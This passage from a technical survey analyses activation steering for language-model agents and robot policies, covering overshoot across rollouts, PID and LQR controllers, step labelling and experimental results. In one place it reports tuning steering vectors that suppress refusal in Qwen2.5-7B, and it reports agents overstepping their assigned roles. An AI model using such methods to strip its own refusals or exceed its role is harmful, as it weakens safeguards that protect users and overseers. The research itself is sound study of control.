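At the first step, a shift of −2 moves the component from 2 to the target, 0. Half of that change carries over, so the next activation is 1 instead of 2 before steering, and the same shift moves it to −1. The component then moves to −1.5 and −1.75 and settles at −2, as far from the target as it was without steering. A constant shift $c$ makes the component settle at $2(1+c)$, so a shift of −1 would make it settle at 0. More generally, if a share $b$ carries over from each step to the next, a constant shift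 $c$ moves the long-run average by $c/(1-b)$. At $b = 0.9$, each unit of shift moves the average by 10.

| Rule applied at every step | Steered component in the long run |
|---|---|
| No steering | 2 |
| Shift by −2, as fitted | −2 |
| MiMiC, if the target class is half as wide as the source class | −2/3 |
| Shift by −2 only if the component is above 1 | alternates between 2/3 and −2/3 |
| Reflect components above 1 to the other side of 1 | 2/3 |
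| Shift by −1 | 0 |
| Set the component to 0 | 0 |

The fourth rule is mean matching with the nearer-mean gate. Each time the gate steers, the next activation falls below the threshold. The gate leaves that one unchanged, which pushes the one after it above the threshold again. The average over the rollout is exactly 0, which matches the target, so a developer who checks only the average would not notice that every step misses the target by 2/3.

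The obvious remedy is to refit the map on steered rollouts, but a full refit can make the shift oscillate. Under a shift of $c$, the average before steering is $2 + c$, so a full refit replaces $c$ with $-(2+c)$. Starting from −2, the shift alternates between −2 and 0 forever. Moving only halfway to the new value gives the correct shift of −1 in one step, whatever the old shift was. Halfway is exactly right only because half of the component carries over. If more than half carried over, the swings of a full refit would grow.

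Setting the component to a fixed value cannot overshoot, because the result does not depend on earlier steps. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, prove that the smallest move that gives an activation $h$ the component $\beta^*$ along a unit vector $v$ is

$$h' = h + (\beta^* - v^\top h)\,v.$$

This robustness requires a larger change to the activations. In the two-dimensional example from the earlier sections, the map with $v$ along the difference of means and $\beta^* = 0$ brings the source mean to the target mean, as mean matching does. Its expected squared change within the source class is 8.4, compared with 5 for mean matching, because it also removes all variation along $v$, along with any other information that component carried.

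### What long conversations show

Multi-turn conversations are the closest text equivalent to a rollout. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts over 20 turns, with settings tuned on the first turn. With a difference-of-means vector, the share of replies that a language model judged both on-concept and fluent fell from 36% to 10%, because the steered model got stuck in repetition loops. With Linear-AcT, which scales and shifts each coordinate separately, the share fell from 52% to 37%. With an instruction in the system prompt, it fell from 91% to 71%.

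These figures fit the example, but the figure for the researchers' own method fell only from 93% to 80%, even though it also adds a fixed direction at every token. The method differs from the difference-of-means vector mainly in its direction, which excludes components that also vary with other concepts. Some of the decline may therefore come from impurities in the vector that build up over time, rather than from pushing too far in the right direction. The follow-up questions were also the same whatever the model answered, so the only feedback came from its own replies.

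In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.3-70B to be dishonest or dismissive and used steering to counteract the instruction. A second copy of the model played the user and reacted to the steered model's replies. The researchers compared a fixed shift with two rules that depend on the activation's component along the steering direction. If the component is on the wrong side of a threshold, one rule sets it to a target value and the other reflects it across the threshold.

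All three methods restored compassion in 40 conversations of ten turns, but only the fixed shift made the text less coherent over time. The fixed shift also caused the most repetition, and the reflection caused the least. In 20 shorter conversations about honesty, the text stayed coherent with all three methods. The two measuring rules adapt the size of the push and also leave activations alone if they are already on the right side of the threshold. The comparison doesn't show which of these advantages matters more.

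Other papers vary the steering strength over time. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes a strength that starts high and then decays for multi-step reasoning. In the one-number example, the ideal schedule also starts high, with a shift of −2 at the first step and −1 at every later one. If the shift decayed to zero, the component would return to 2. Decay to zero makes sense only if early steering permanently changes the agent's course. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) instead fixes the total amount of steering and compares a gate based only on the current token with one that steers more where the generation lags behind its target.

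### Labelling the steps of a rollout

People can label a comment as toxic by reading it. An agent's step is harder to label, because opening a password file may be part of an authorised security check or the start of a theft. The simplest solution is to label whole rollouts and give every step the label of its rollout, but this weakens the map. Suppose that only a share $q$ of the steps in bad rollouts really have the unwanted property, and that the others look like steps from good rollouts. The difference of means is then

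$$q\,(\mu_t - \mu_s),$$

where $\mu_s$ is the mean of the truly unwanted steps. If one step in five is unwanted, the shift is only a fifth as long as it should be. Bad rollouts may also differ in other ways, for example because their tasks are harder or their inputs contain more error messages, and the difference of means includes these differences at full size.

A more informative label is whether intervening at that step would have changed the outcome. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *From Uncertainty to Action*, but they steered the agent by inserting a message into its context, not by editing its activations. They recorded 1,864 rollouts by two agents in three environments: writing code for simulated apps, doing household tasks in a text world, and shopping online. For every step except the last, they replayed the rollout up to that point, inserted a message such as a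 critique or a stronger model's suggestion, and let the agent finish. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

For the app tasks, they then tested whether the agent's uncertainty shows when to intervene. A classifier using 14 measures of uncertainty ranked a random failed rollout as riskier than a random successful one up to 73% of the time. But the measures that were good at spotting failing rollouts were not the ones that found the step where help was useful. For one type of message, even the best measure's ranking of the steps had a median correlation of only 0.15 with their ranking by actual benefit. A gate that detects a failing rollout may therefore still steer at the wrong step.

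Intervening with a message at a random step lowered the average score of successful rollouts by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Li, Duan and colleagues therefore trained a monitor on the measured outcomes and limited how many successful rollouts it could disturb. The monitor improved results in all 12 combinations of environment, agent and mode of use, by 7.8 points on average.

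The same method could produce labels for activation steering, but this would require collecting new ones. The best steps differed widely among the four types of message tested, with correlations of 0.02 to 0.19, so there is little reason to expect an edit to the activations to help at the same steps as a message.

In practice, gates rely on signals that are easier to obtain. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) describes earlier work that trained a linear probe on truthful and untruthful trajectories and used its output to adjust the steering strength. In the robot trials of *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), a human operator decided when the robot had failed and needed steering, and the paper leaves automatic triggering to future research.

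### From wording to actions

The clearest argument for why a shift suppresses toxic text is that it lowers the logits of insults in every context. This argument does not carry over to actions, because harmful actions usually don't involve distinctive tokens. For example, the command that deletes a temporary file has almost the same tokens as the one that deletes a customer's database. Making those tokens less likely would hinder ordinary work, and the agent could still reach the same result with another command.

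Steering therefore has to change how the model assesses the situation before it chooses an action. This requires editing an earlier layer, where equalizing the classes' mean activations guarantees little about the output. Many edits will change the reasoning text without changing the action. An agent could express more concern about the database and still delete it. A toxicity classifier applied to the transcript would score this as an improvement, so the test has to measure what happened in the environment.

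The gap is smaller when an agent acts by talking. Herbster and colleagues steered the impostors in the deception game Among Us towards honesty, and their opponents' win rate rose from 49% to as much as 95%.

### How small rates add up

A low rate of unwanted output per step can still mean a high rate per rollout. If each step has a probability $p$ of an unwanted act and the steps are independent, the share of $n$-step rollouts with at least one such act is

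$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a steered model produces the unwanted output on 2% of steps, and steps are independent, 64% of 50-step rollouts will contain it at least once. Halving the rate to 1% still leaves it in 39% of rollouts. Keeping that share below 5% would require a rate of about 0.1% per step.

Real steps are not independent, so the average rate alone is a poor guide to how many rollouts contain an unwanted act. At an average of 2% per step, the share of affected rollouts could be as low as 2%, if those rollouts go wrong at every step, or as high as 100%, if each rollout goes wrong exactly once. Feedback from earlier unwanted acts changes how many more follow, but not the share of affected rollouts, because it begins only after the first unwanted act. A developer should therefore report the share of affected rollouts and the number of unwanted acts in each, as well as the rate per step.

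The gate's false alarms add up in the same way. In the two-dimensional example, the gate wrongly steered 13% of target activations. At that rate, 99.9% of harmless 50-step rollouts would include at least one wrongly steered step. This assumes one decision per step, but a gate usually decides at every token.

Limiting each edit is also not enough to keep a long rollout close to the unsteered one. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), which steers language-model agents, lowers the steering strength whenever the next-token distribution would move too far from the unsteered one in KL divergence. But divergences add up over a sequence. A limit of 0.01 per token allows a total of 100 over 10,000 tokens, which is so large that the steered rollout could be completely different.

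### PID steering

In control theory, a feedback controller measures how far a system is from its target and sets the next correction accordingly, as a thermostat does. Two recent methods apply this idea to steering, but they treat the model's layers as the time steps. The process runs from the first layer to the last and repeats for every token.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, begin with the error at layer $k$, which is the difference $r(k) = \mu_t(k) - \mu_s(k)$ between the class means. They add the following vector to the source activations:

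$$u(k) = K_p\, r(k) + K_i\,\big(r(0) + r(1) + \dots + r(k-1)\big) + K_d\,\big(r(k) - r(k-1)\big).$$

PID steering is named for its three terms. The proportional term pushes against the current error, the integral term pushes against the sum of earlier errors, and the derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. The constants $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ set their weights. With only the proportional term, the method is an ordinary difference-of-means shift at every layer.

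They show that the average error $\bar e$ changes from layer to layer as

$$\bar e(k+1) = \bar A(k)\,\big(\bar e(k) - u(k)\big) + w(k),$$

where $\bar A(k)$ is the average Jacobian of the layer, the matrix that describes how small changes in its input affect its output. The disturbance $w(k)$ collects what this linear description leaves out. A shift in proportion to the error never quite removes a lasting disturbance. With a single number, $\bar A = 1$ and $w = 1$, the error settles at 2 if $K_p = ½$. Even with $K_p = 1$, which closes the gap completely at each layer, the error is 1 again at the next, because the disturbance enters after the correction.

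The integral term keeps growing until the error is gone, so it comes to cancel the disturbance $w$ in advance. It can cancel only the part of $w$ that a change in the layer's input can produce. It also tends to overshoot, because the accumulated sum keeps pushing after the error has reached zero. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues prove that the derivative term does not make the first overshoot larger, and in their experiments the overshoot became much smaller with it. These results describe the long run, though, and one of their two demonstrations used a randomly initialised network with 150 layers. The models they steer have far fewer layers, so the error may not settle before the last one.

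On 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, PID steering lowered the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51% for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% for Llama-3-8B. Most of this reduction comes from the proportional term, since mean matching at every layer, fitted in order, lowered the shares to 0.68% and 1.21%. The further improvement is uncertain because the standard deviations over ten runs were 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points.

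### Activation-LQR

PID steering computes its vectors in advance from the class means, so at run time it adds the same vectors whatever the current activation is. Skifstad and colleagues point out that this is not really feedback. Their method, Activation-LQR, measures the activation at every layer while the model runs. It uses the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool from 1960, which chooses the corrections $u_k$ that minimise

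$$\delta z_T^\top Q_T\, \delta z_T + \sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\big(\delta z_k^\top Q_k\, \delta z_k + u_k^\top R_k\, u_k\big), \qquad \delta z_{k+1} \approx A_k\,\delta z_k + u_k.$$

Here $\delta z_k$ is the deviation from the target at layer $k$, and $A_k$ is the layer's Jacobian at the mean activation of the target examples. The matrices $Q_k$ set the penalty for missing the target, and the matrices $R_k$ set the penalty for changing the activations. LEACE and mean matching make the smallest change that satisfies an exact condition. Activation-LQR balances the size of the change against the deviation from the target, and accounts for how an edit at one layer propagates through later layers.

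The solution comes from a recursion that runs backwards from the last layer. It starts with $S_T = Q_T$, and at each layer computes

$$K_k = (S_{k+1} + R_k)^{-1} S_{k+1} A_k, \qquad S_k = A_k^\top S_{k+1}(A_k - K_k) + Q_k.$$

When the activation is a single number and $A = Q = R = 1$, the gain $K$ in the early layers is about 0.62, so each of these layers corrects about 62% of the deviation. If the penalty on changing the activation is nine times as large ($R = 9$), the gain falls to 0.28.

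When the model runs, the method adds

$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k^\top z_k)\,K_k v_k,$$

where $z_k$ is the last token's activation, $v_k$ is the unit vector along the difference of means and $\beta_k^*$ is the desired component, a tunable multiple of the distance between the means. The bracket is the same error as in the map that sets a component to a fixed value. The gains are computed only once, because computing Jacobians is slow. This relies on each layer having similar Jacobians for different texts. In Gemma-2-2B, a similarity score between 0 and 1 reached about 0.8 in early and late layers, but only about 0.5 in the middle layers even for related prompts.

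Skifstad and colleagues also bound the deviation at each layer:

$$\|\delta z_k\| \le \|\hat\Phi_{k,1}\|\,\|\delta z_1\| + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \|\hat\Phi_{k,i+1}\|\Big(\|\varepsilon_i\| + \tfrac{L_i}{2}\|\delta z_i\|^2\Big).$$

$\hat\Phi_{k,i}$ is the product of the matrices $A_j - K_j$ from layer $i$ to layer $k-1$, $\varepsilon_i$ is the error from using mean activations as the reference path, and $L_i$ measures the curvature of layer $i$. If the products shrink quickly enough, early errors fade. However, the bound assumes a controller that corrects deviations in every direction, while $u_k$ responds only to the component along $v_k$, so the bound doesn't directly cover the method as implemented.

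The table shows their toxicity results. Each cell gives the share of toxic continuations, followed by the text's perplexity under another model. Setpoint PID is their own variant of PID steering, which measures the current activation.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.16% / 8.95 | 5.14% / 6.74 | 3.26% / 8.30 |
| Mean matching at every layer | 0.50% / 8.70 | 0.72% / 7.92 | 3.64% / 10.03 |
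| PID steering | 0.86% / 8.20 | 0.70% / 7.59 | 3.52% / 8.99 |
| Setpoint PID | 0.80% / 11.68 | 0.66% / 8.10 | 0.60% / 8.17 |
| Activation-LQR | 0.18% / 12.26 | 0.12% / 8.35 | 0.12% / 9.01 |

Activation-LQR has the lowest toxicity for all three models. The paper describes the increase in perplexity as minimal, which is fair for Qwen but not for Gemma, where it is 37%. On Qwen, mean matching and PID steering had no effect, while both methods that measure the current activation worked. This suggests that the measurement helps, although those two methods also have a tunable target, which the others lack.

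On TruthfulQA, Activation-LQR raised the same Qwen model's combined score for true and informative answers from 53% to 76%, but the model's accuracy on the MMLU knowledge exam fell from 79% to 72%. With Llama-3-8B, Setpoint PID scored 63.0% and Activation-LQR 63.6%, so planning across layers added little for that model.

### Controlling an agent's steps instead of its layers

Neither controller carries information from one token to the next. Over an agent's steps, PID steering applies the same fixed set of shifts, so it can overshoot like the shift of −2 in the one-number example. Activation-LQR is less likely to overshoot because it pushes less when the activation is already near its target. If its net effect were to remove 90% of the component at each step, the component would settle at about 0.11. Skifstad and colleagues state that their planning does not account for the generation of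 successive tokens. They suggest extending it by treating the random choice of each token as a disturbance, but that would still leave out the environment.

A controller with memory across steps could find the right shift without anyone knowing how much carries over from one step to the next. Suppose that in the one-number example, the developer starts with no shift and after each step subtracts half of the current component from the shift. The steered component then goes from 2 to 1, 0, −0.5, −0.5, −0.25 and 0, and after small further swings settles at 0, with a shift of −1. This rule is the integral term of PID steering, applied across the agent's steps instead of across layers.

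*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies this approach to models that control robots. At each time step, a controller measures the difference between a target and the current value of a concept, such as the height of the robot's movement, and adjusts the steering coefficients accordingly. According to the paper, constant coefficients often make the robot worse at its task because they don't adapt to the changing environment. Height is easy to measure, but for a concept such as deception, the controller would depend on a probe, and an error in the probe would affect every later correction.

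To plan ahead as Activation-LQR does, a developer would also need to know how an edit at one step changes the activations at the next. The developer can compute this effect for a layer with the Jacobian, but for a website or another person would have to estimate it from many rollouts with small random changes to the steering. A linear model may still fit badly because an agent's actions are discrete. A small edit often leaves the action unchanged, but a slightly larger one can switch the agent to a different command and change the rest of the rollout.

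The quadratic cost is also a poor measure of many of the harms that matter with agents. It sums deviations over all steps, so many small improvements can offset one large deviation. That is reasonable for tone, but not for an irreversible act such as deleting a database, where correcting the activation one step later is too late. For such acts, the plan would need to limit the probability that they happen at all during the rollout.

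## Has activation steering worked on agents in experiments?

Steering has changed what agents do, and sometimes how often they succeed, in text environments and on robots. Most experiments add a plain steering vector. One includes mean matching as a baseline, and another makes the smallest change that brings a linear prediction into an allowed range. None applies LEACE, MiMiC or MidSteer to an agent.

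### Agents that act through text

*Neural Procedural Memory* tested steering as a replacement for written advice. The agents were three small language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, working in four simulated environments: household chores described in text (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop), school science experiments (ScienceWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). The researchers had each model attempt every training task 16 times and recorded its activations. For a new task, they looked up the eight most similar training tasks and built a steering vector from the contrast between good and bad behaviour in them. The contrast was either between successful and failed attempts, or between the useful steps of a failed attempt and steps that repeated a command or triggered an error.

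The vector is not a difference of means. The researchers centre the paired activations and take the first principal component, the direction in which the centred activations vary most. If each pair is centred on its own midpoint, and $d_i$ is the difference within pair $i$, this direction is the unit vector $v$ that maximises

$$\frac1n\sum_i (v^\top d_i)^2 = (v^\top\bar d)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(v^\top d_i),$$

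where $\bar d$ is the average difference. The last term rewards directions in which the pairs disagree. So the vector lies close to the difference of means only if most pairs differ in the same direction, and the optimality result for mean matching does not cover it.

The table gives the success rate on ALFWorld, followed by the average score over all four environments.

| Method | MiniCPM3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
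|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 23.9 / 22.6 | 30.6 / 28.1 | 39.6 / 30.6 |
| Fixed vector, contrastive activation addition | 23.9 / 18.6 | 26.9 / 16.8 | 47.0 / 22.8 |
| Fixed vector, "mass-mean" | 26.9 / 24.7 | 29.1 / 26.0 | 49.3 / 31.9 |
| Vector built for each task | 31.3 / 28.9 | 40.3 / 31.4 | 56.7 / 36.3 |
| Written workflows | 32.8 / 32.7 | 53.0 / 34.2 | 62.7 / 37.9 |
| Vector built for each task, plus workflows | 38.8 / 34.5 | 61.2 / 37.6 | 66.4 / 41.9 |

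These scores measure what the agents achieved in the environment, not how they worded things. The ALFWorld percentages are consistent with a test set of 134 tasks, in which case steering raised the number Qwen3-8B solved from 53 to 76. A gain that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two smaller models' gains of 10 and 13 tasks could be.

Written step-by-step workflows did better than steering on average for all three models, and combining the two did best. Steering also saved no time at the start of a task, because looking up examples, computing the vector and choosing its strength took roughly 0.29 seconds, about as long as processing the written workflow. Steering does leave more room in the model's context.

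The two fixed vectors are the closest in this experiment to mean matching, because they are mean differences over the whole training set. One of them lowered the average score of all three models and cut Qwen3-8B's WebShop score from 46 to 21. The researchers attribute their own method's better results to its choice of relevant examples. Their analysis of the vectors partly supports this, since signals for task-specific behaviour, such as placing an object, were strongest with a moderate number of examples and weakened as more were added. But their method also computes the direction differently, which may explain part of the improvement.

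A bigger gap is that the comparison includes no random vector. The agents always choose the most likely token, so they can get stuck repeating a command that fails, and almost any disturbance might free them. In one task, an agent with written instructions kept trying to put a CD into a safe although it was not holding the CD. The steered agent put both CDs into the safe, but a random vector might also have broken the loop.

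*Mind Your Own Role* steered teams of agents that write software together. In such a team, the code reviewer should only comment on the code, but it often rewrites the code itself. For each role, the researchers ran the model on the same subtasks with and without the role's instructions, and took the difference between the mean activations as the steering vector $v$. While the agent writes, a linear classifier estimates the probability $p$ that it is overstepping its role, and the activation becomes

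$$h' = h + \alpha\, p\, v.$$

The method uses a plain difference-of-means vector with a soft gate. The researchers built the vectors and classifiers on one collection of software tasks and tested them on another with 1,200 tasks. In the team system ChatDev, running on Qwen2.5-7B, the share of tasks with any overstepping fell from 42.7% to 7.8%. Adding examples to the prompt lowered it only to 25.9%, and fine-tuning lowered it to 11.5%. A language model judged what counted as overstepping, but the software's executability score also rose from 0.87 to 0.96, and the team needed 38% less time.

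The ablation is useful evidence about gates. It compares three ways of deciding how strongly to steer:

| Steering rule | ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B: overstepping / quality | MetaGPT with Llama-3.1-8B: overstepping / quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% / 0.755 | 25.3% / 0.685 |
| Same strength at every token | 5.9% / 0.821 | 6.8% / 0.742 |
| On only if $p$ exceeds ½ | 9.8% / 0.822 | 10.5% / 0.751 |
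| In proportion to $p$ | 7.8% / 0.838 | 7.8% / 0.761 |

Constant steering prevented the most overstepping, but it occasionally made the agents produce meaningless output. The hard gate missed more cases of overstepping. Scaling the steering by the probability gave the best software, although the differences in quality are small and reported without error margins. These results suggest that a soft gate may be worth the loss of optimality for mean matching and MiMiC.

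### Does a vector tuned in chat still work in an agent?

Developers usually choose a steering vector and its strength by testing on single chat prompts. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared the same vectors in chat and in an agent loop, where the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. The tools were dummies with fixed outputs, so the experiment measured the model's responses, not whether it completed a task.

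Pinto tested many steering strengths in chat and in an agent loop, fitted an S-shaped curve to each set of results, and compared the midpoints, the strengths at which the vector has half of its full effect. For suppressing refusal in Qwen2.5-7B, the midpoint was 17.0 in chat and 6.2 in the agent loop. Gemma-3-12B's midpoint as an agent was 62% of its chat midpoint. Llama-3.1-8B's was about 21% higher than in chat, and Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear difference. So, depending on the model, a strength that works well in chat may be far too high or slightly too low for an agent.

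Comparing the chat and agent settings at a single strength can hide this. If the agent's curve is the chat curve shifted towards lower strengths, the agent seems much more sensitive at weak strengths and about equally sensitive at strong ones. For one Qwen2.5-7B vector, the ratio of the effects in the two settings ranged from 10.1 to 0.8, depending on the strength.

Even the fitted curves can mislead. With OLMo-2-7B, one vector's effect in the agent loop rose to 0.995 at strength 30, then fell to about zero at strength 43 because the text had become incoherent. The fit placed the midpoint at 37, which made the agent look much less sensitive than the chat model. Measured by the strength at which the effect first passed one half, the agent looked more sensitive. Pinto excluded this case from the main result.

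Least-squares maps have a natural strength of 1, but a map fitted on chat activations gives them the target mean of the chat data, and the same shift may not suit activations in a long transcript full of tool results. Fitting the map on the agent's own activations is safer.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that steering an agent toward a particular action worked no better than adding a random vector. The researchers could predict how settled the agent's choice of action was from the activations at its last few reasoning tokens. These predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values, compared with 0.64 for a prediction from length alone. But when the researchers added a vector associated with a particular action to the same activations, the agent switched to that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random vector of equal magnitude.

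This does not rule out steering the agent's actions. The researchers edited only some layers and directions, and they had no vector known to work on this model with which to confirm that their set-up could detect an effect. Skipping a single attention or feed-forward block changed the action in up to 29.2% of cases, so some edits clearly affected the decision. But the experiment illustrates how an internal state can be readable without giving any control over what the agent does.

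### Robots and other agents that are not chatbots

Researchers began steering agents at about the same time as chatbots. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a small network trained to find cheese in mazes. They identified eleven channels, or grids of activations, that track where the cheese is. By changing these channels by hand, or by combining activations from different mazes, they could partly control where the network went. These edits relied on knowing what the channels represented, not on a fitted map.

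More recent work steers vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. The experiment closest to the least-squares maps comes from Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They first fit a linear predictor $\hat\xi = w^\top h + b$ of some feature of the behaviour, such as which part of a mug the robot will grasp. At run time, they leave the activation alone if the prediction lies in an allowed interval. Otherwise they make the smallest change that moves the prediction to the nearest end of the interval, $\xi^*$:

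$$h' = h + (\xi^* - \hat\xi)\,\frac{w}{\|w\|^2}.$$

To apply this, they average the activations over all token positions, compute the shift for that average, and add it at every position. Using the same shift at every position minimizes the sum of the squared shift lengths for a given change in the average.

The map resembles the one that sets a component to a fixed value, but it allows a range of values. It also resembles LEACE. If the feature has two values and the predictor comes from ordinary regression, $w$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. LEACE measures the concept along that direction and moves the activation along $\delta$, while this controller uses $w$ for both. In the two-dimensional example, a move along $w$ of squared length 4.1 gives the source mean the same reading as the target mean, while a move along $\delta$ would need squared length 5. But the move along $w$ leaves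 the source mean at (0.73, −0.59) instead of (0, 0), so a different linear classifier can still tell the classes apart.

This weaker condition was enough on the robot. The table shows how often the robot made the preferred choice. "Value vectors" is an earlier steering method that overwrites the activations of selected neurons.

| Preferred choice | Unsteered | Prompt | Value vectors | Smallest shift |
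|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a wine bottle at its base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Lift a full mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Put a banana in the blender, not a fork | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Put a glass bowl in the oven, not a plastic one | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The last three rows come from a physical robot arm, with 50 rollouts for each method. The robot picked up an object every time, so steering changed which object it chose without making it worse at picking things up. Buurmeijer and colleagues did not check whether it then finished the blender or oven task. A perfect score in 50 rollouts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%, which would be high for a mistake like putting a fork in a blender.

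The experiment has no random-vector control. A random vector could easily change a choice that was nearly even, but it would be unlikely to produce the right object every time in both tasks. A more serious limitation is that the researchers fitted their predictors on the same 50 unsteered rollouts that serve as the baseline. The results show that the method works in a scene for which it has data, but they provide little evidence about new scenes. In another task, limiting how high the robot lifted an object, simply clipping the robot's movement commands also worked well. Steering is more useful for properties that are hard to determine from a single command, such as which object the robot is about to choose.

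Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026) judged linear steering much less favourably in *DiMaS*. They tried to change the speed and vertical movement of simulated robots controlled by π0.5, the model that Buurmeijer and colleagues steered, and by the smaller SmolVLA. One of their baselines is mean matching, for example from slow to fast movement, with a linear classifier as the gate.

This baseline often left the speed unchanged, and attempts to speed the robot up and to slow it down often changed the speed in the same direction. Another baseline, modelled on the method of Buurmeijer and colleagues, shifts the activation until a regression predicts the wanted speed. It was similarly inconsistent.

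Their own method, DiMaS, uses optimal transport and doesn't require an affine map. It computes a plan that pairs stored slow activations with stored fast ones. For a new activation, it finds the nearest stored source activation and moves the new one halfway to the point the plan maps that stored activation to. Moving it the whole way changed the speed more but made the robot fail more often. On a set of long tasks, the halfway version slowed the robot significantly and lowered its success rate from 96% to 90%. Reducing vertical movement caused more failures, because a robot that keeps its gripper low cannot lift an object into a basket.

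Khayatan and colleagues explain the failure of mean matching by showing that the slow and fast activations form clouds of different shapes, so a fixed shift cannot turn one into the other. The same problem motivated MiMiC to match covariances as well. They tested a translation and a far more flexible map, but not MiMiC's affine map, which is between the two in flexibility, so their experiment doesn't show whether an affine map would have been enough.

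The location of the edit also differs. Mean matching acted on the part of the model that processes images and language, where a linear classifier distinguished slow from fast with at most 87% accuracy. DiMaS acted on the part that produces the movements, where accuracy was close to 100%. The regression baseline failed in both parts, so location cannot fully explain the difference. The two papers may also have reached different results because they steered different kinds of behaviour. A small edit at the right moment may be enough to change which of two objects is chosen, while speed depends on every step.

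Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, offer a theory of when a linear shift should work. Suppose the robot draws a movement plan $u$ from a softmax distribution $\pi_0$, and $\psi(u)$ is the outcome of that plan, such as the final height of a mug. Suppose also that steering with strength $\alpha$ adds $\alpha\,\psi(u)$ to the logit of every plan. Then

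$$\pi_\alpha(u) \propto \pi_0(u)\,e^{\alpha\psi(u)}, \qquad \frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[\psi] = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\alpha}(\psi) \ge 0.$$

Stronger steering can therefore never lower the average outcome. The argument is similar to the one about insults at the last layer, but with whole movement plans instead of tokens. The formula also shows that once nearly all the probability is on the most extreme plans, the variance is close to zero, so steering more strongly has almost no effect.

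The assumption is demanding because it requires the activation to predict the outcome of every plan exactly and the robot's policy to have this softmax form. Jeong and colleagues first built a small simulated system that satisfies both conditions. In it, the average sideways position rose from 0 to 0.13 at strength 4 and to 0.26 at strength 8, as the theory predicts.

They then steered OpenVLA-OFT, a trained robot model, in simulation. For each situation, they computed the activation change that would most raise the predicted outcome by altering the planned movement. Because this change depends on the situation, it is neither a fixed steering vector nor a fitted affine map. The outcomes were distances and heights of mugs and of the robot's gripper. Raising the steering strength from −8 to 8 shifted them by 9 to 13 millimetres in the intended direction, while random activation changes of the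 same size shifted them by less than 2 millimetres.

For comparison, steering along the direction that best predicts a quantity's current value clearly moved the outcome as intended for only two of seven quantities, and for one it moved the outcome 11 millimetres the wrong way. A direction that predicts where a mug is need not control where the model moves it. A map fitted on activations labelled by the present situation could have the same weakness, whichever condition it satisfies.

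When Jeong and colleagues steered through six rounds of planning in a row, the effect added up. After 2.4 seconds, the gripper was 20 centimetres from a white mug when they steered it away, 11.8 centimetres without steering and 9 centimetres when they steered it towards the mug. Steering it towards a second mug brought it only a few centimetres closer to that mug, and it still went to the white one first.

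Two more robot studies report encouraging results that are hard to interpret. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* reports that robots navigating real rooms succeeded 37.2% of the time without steering and 74.4% with it. These percentages are consistent with 43 trials. The robot first tried without steering and succeeded in 16. An operator then applied steering in the 27 failures, and the robot recovered in 16 of them. Because the robot got a second chance only with steering, some of those recoveries might have happened without it. There is stronger evidence that the vector changed the model. It increased how often the model reasoned before it moved, to between 20% and 100% depending on the setting, while a random vector never raised this above 3%.

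*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), which has nothing to do with the COAST of Nguyen and colleagues, multiplies a robot model's activations by a matrix built from conceptors. In the standard definition, a conceptor is the matrix $C$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\|h - Ch\|^2 + \gamma\,\|C\|_F^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad C = M(M+\gamma I)^{-1} \quad\text{with } M = \mathbb{E}[hh^\top].$$

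It is also a least-squares map, but it balances the change to the activations against the size of the matrix and has no condition on a concept. It leaves directions in which activations are large almost unchanged and shrinks the others. The study contrasts successful rollouts with failed ones. In steered rollouts that succeeded, the activations stayed close to those of earlier successes, while in steered rollouts that failed, they often drifted back. This fits the idea that steering has to keep working throughout a rollout. However, activations also reflect what the robot sees, so a succeeding robot will have activations like those of earlier successes, whatever the reason it succeeds.

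### The missing experiment

These studies leave a gap, because none of them combines a fitted map with a random control and a measure of task success.

| Study | Intervention | What changed | Random control in the main comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Procedural Memory* | Plain vector, chosen for each task | Actions and task success | No |
| *Mind Your Own Role* | Plain vector with a soft gate | Division of work and software quality | No |
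| Pinto | Plain vector | Responses; tasks not scored | Yes |
| *The belief-action gap in language model agents* | Plain vector | Nothing beyond the random effect | Yes |
| Buurmeijer and colleagues | Smallest shift that satisfies a linear prediction | Choice of grasp and object | No |
| Khayatan and colleagues | Gated mean matching | No consistent change | No |
| Khayatan and colleagues | Nonlinear optimal transport | Speed, with some loss of task success | No |
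| Jeong and colleagues | Direction recomputed in each situation | Path of the gripper; task success not scored | Yes |

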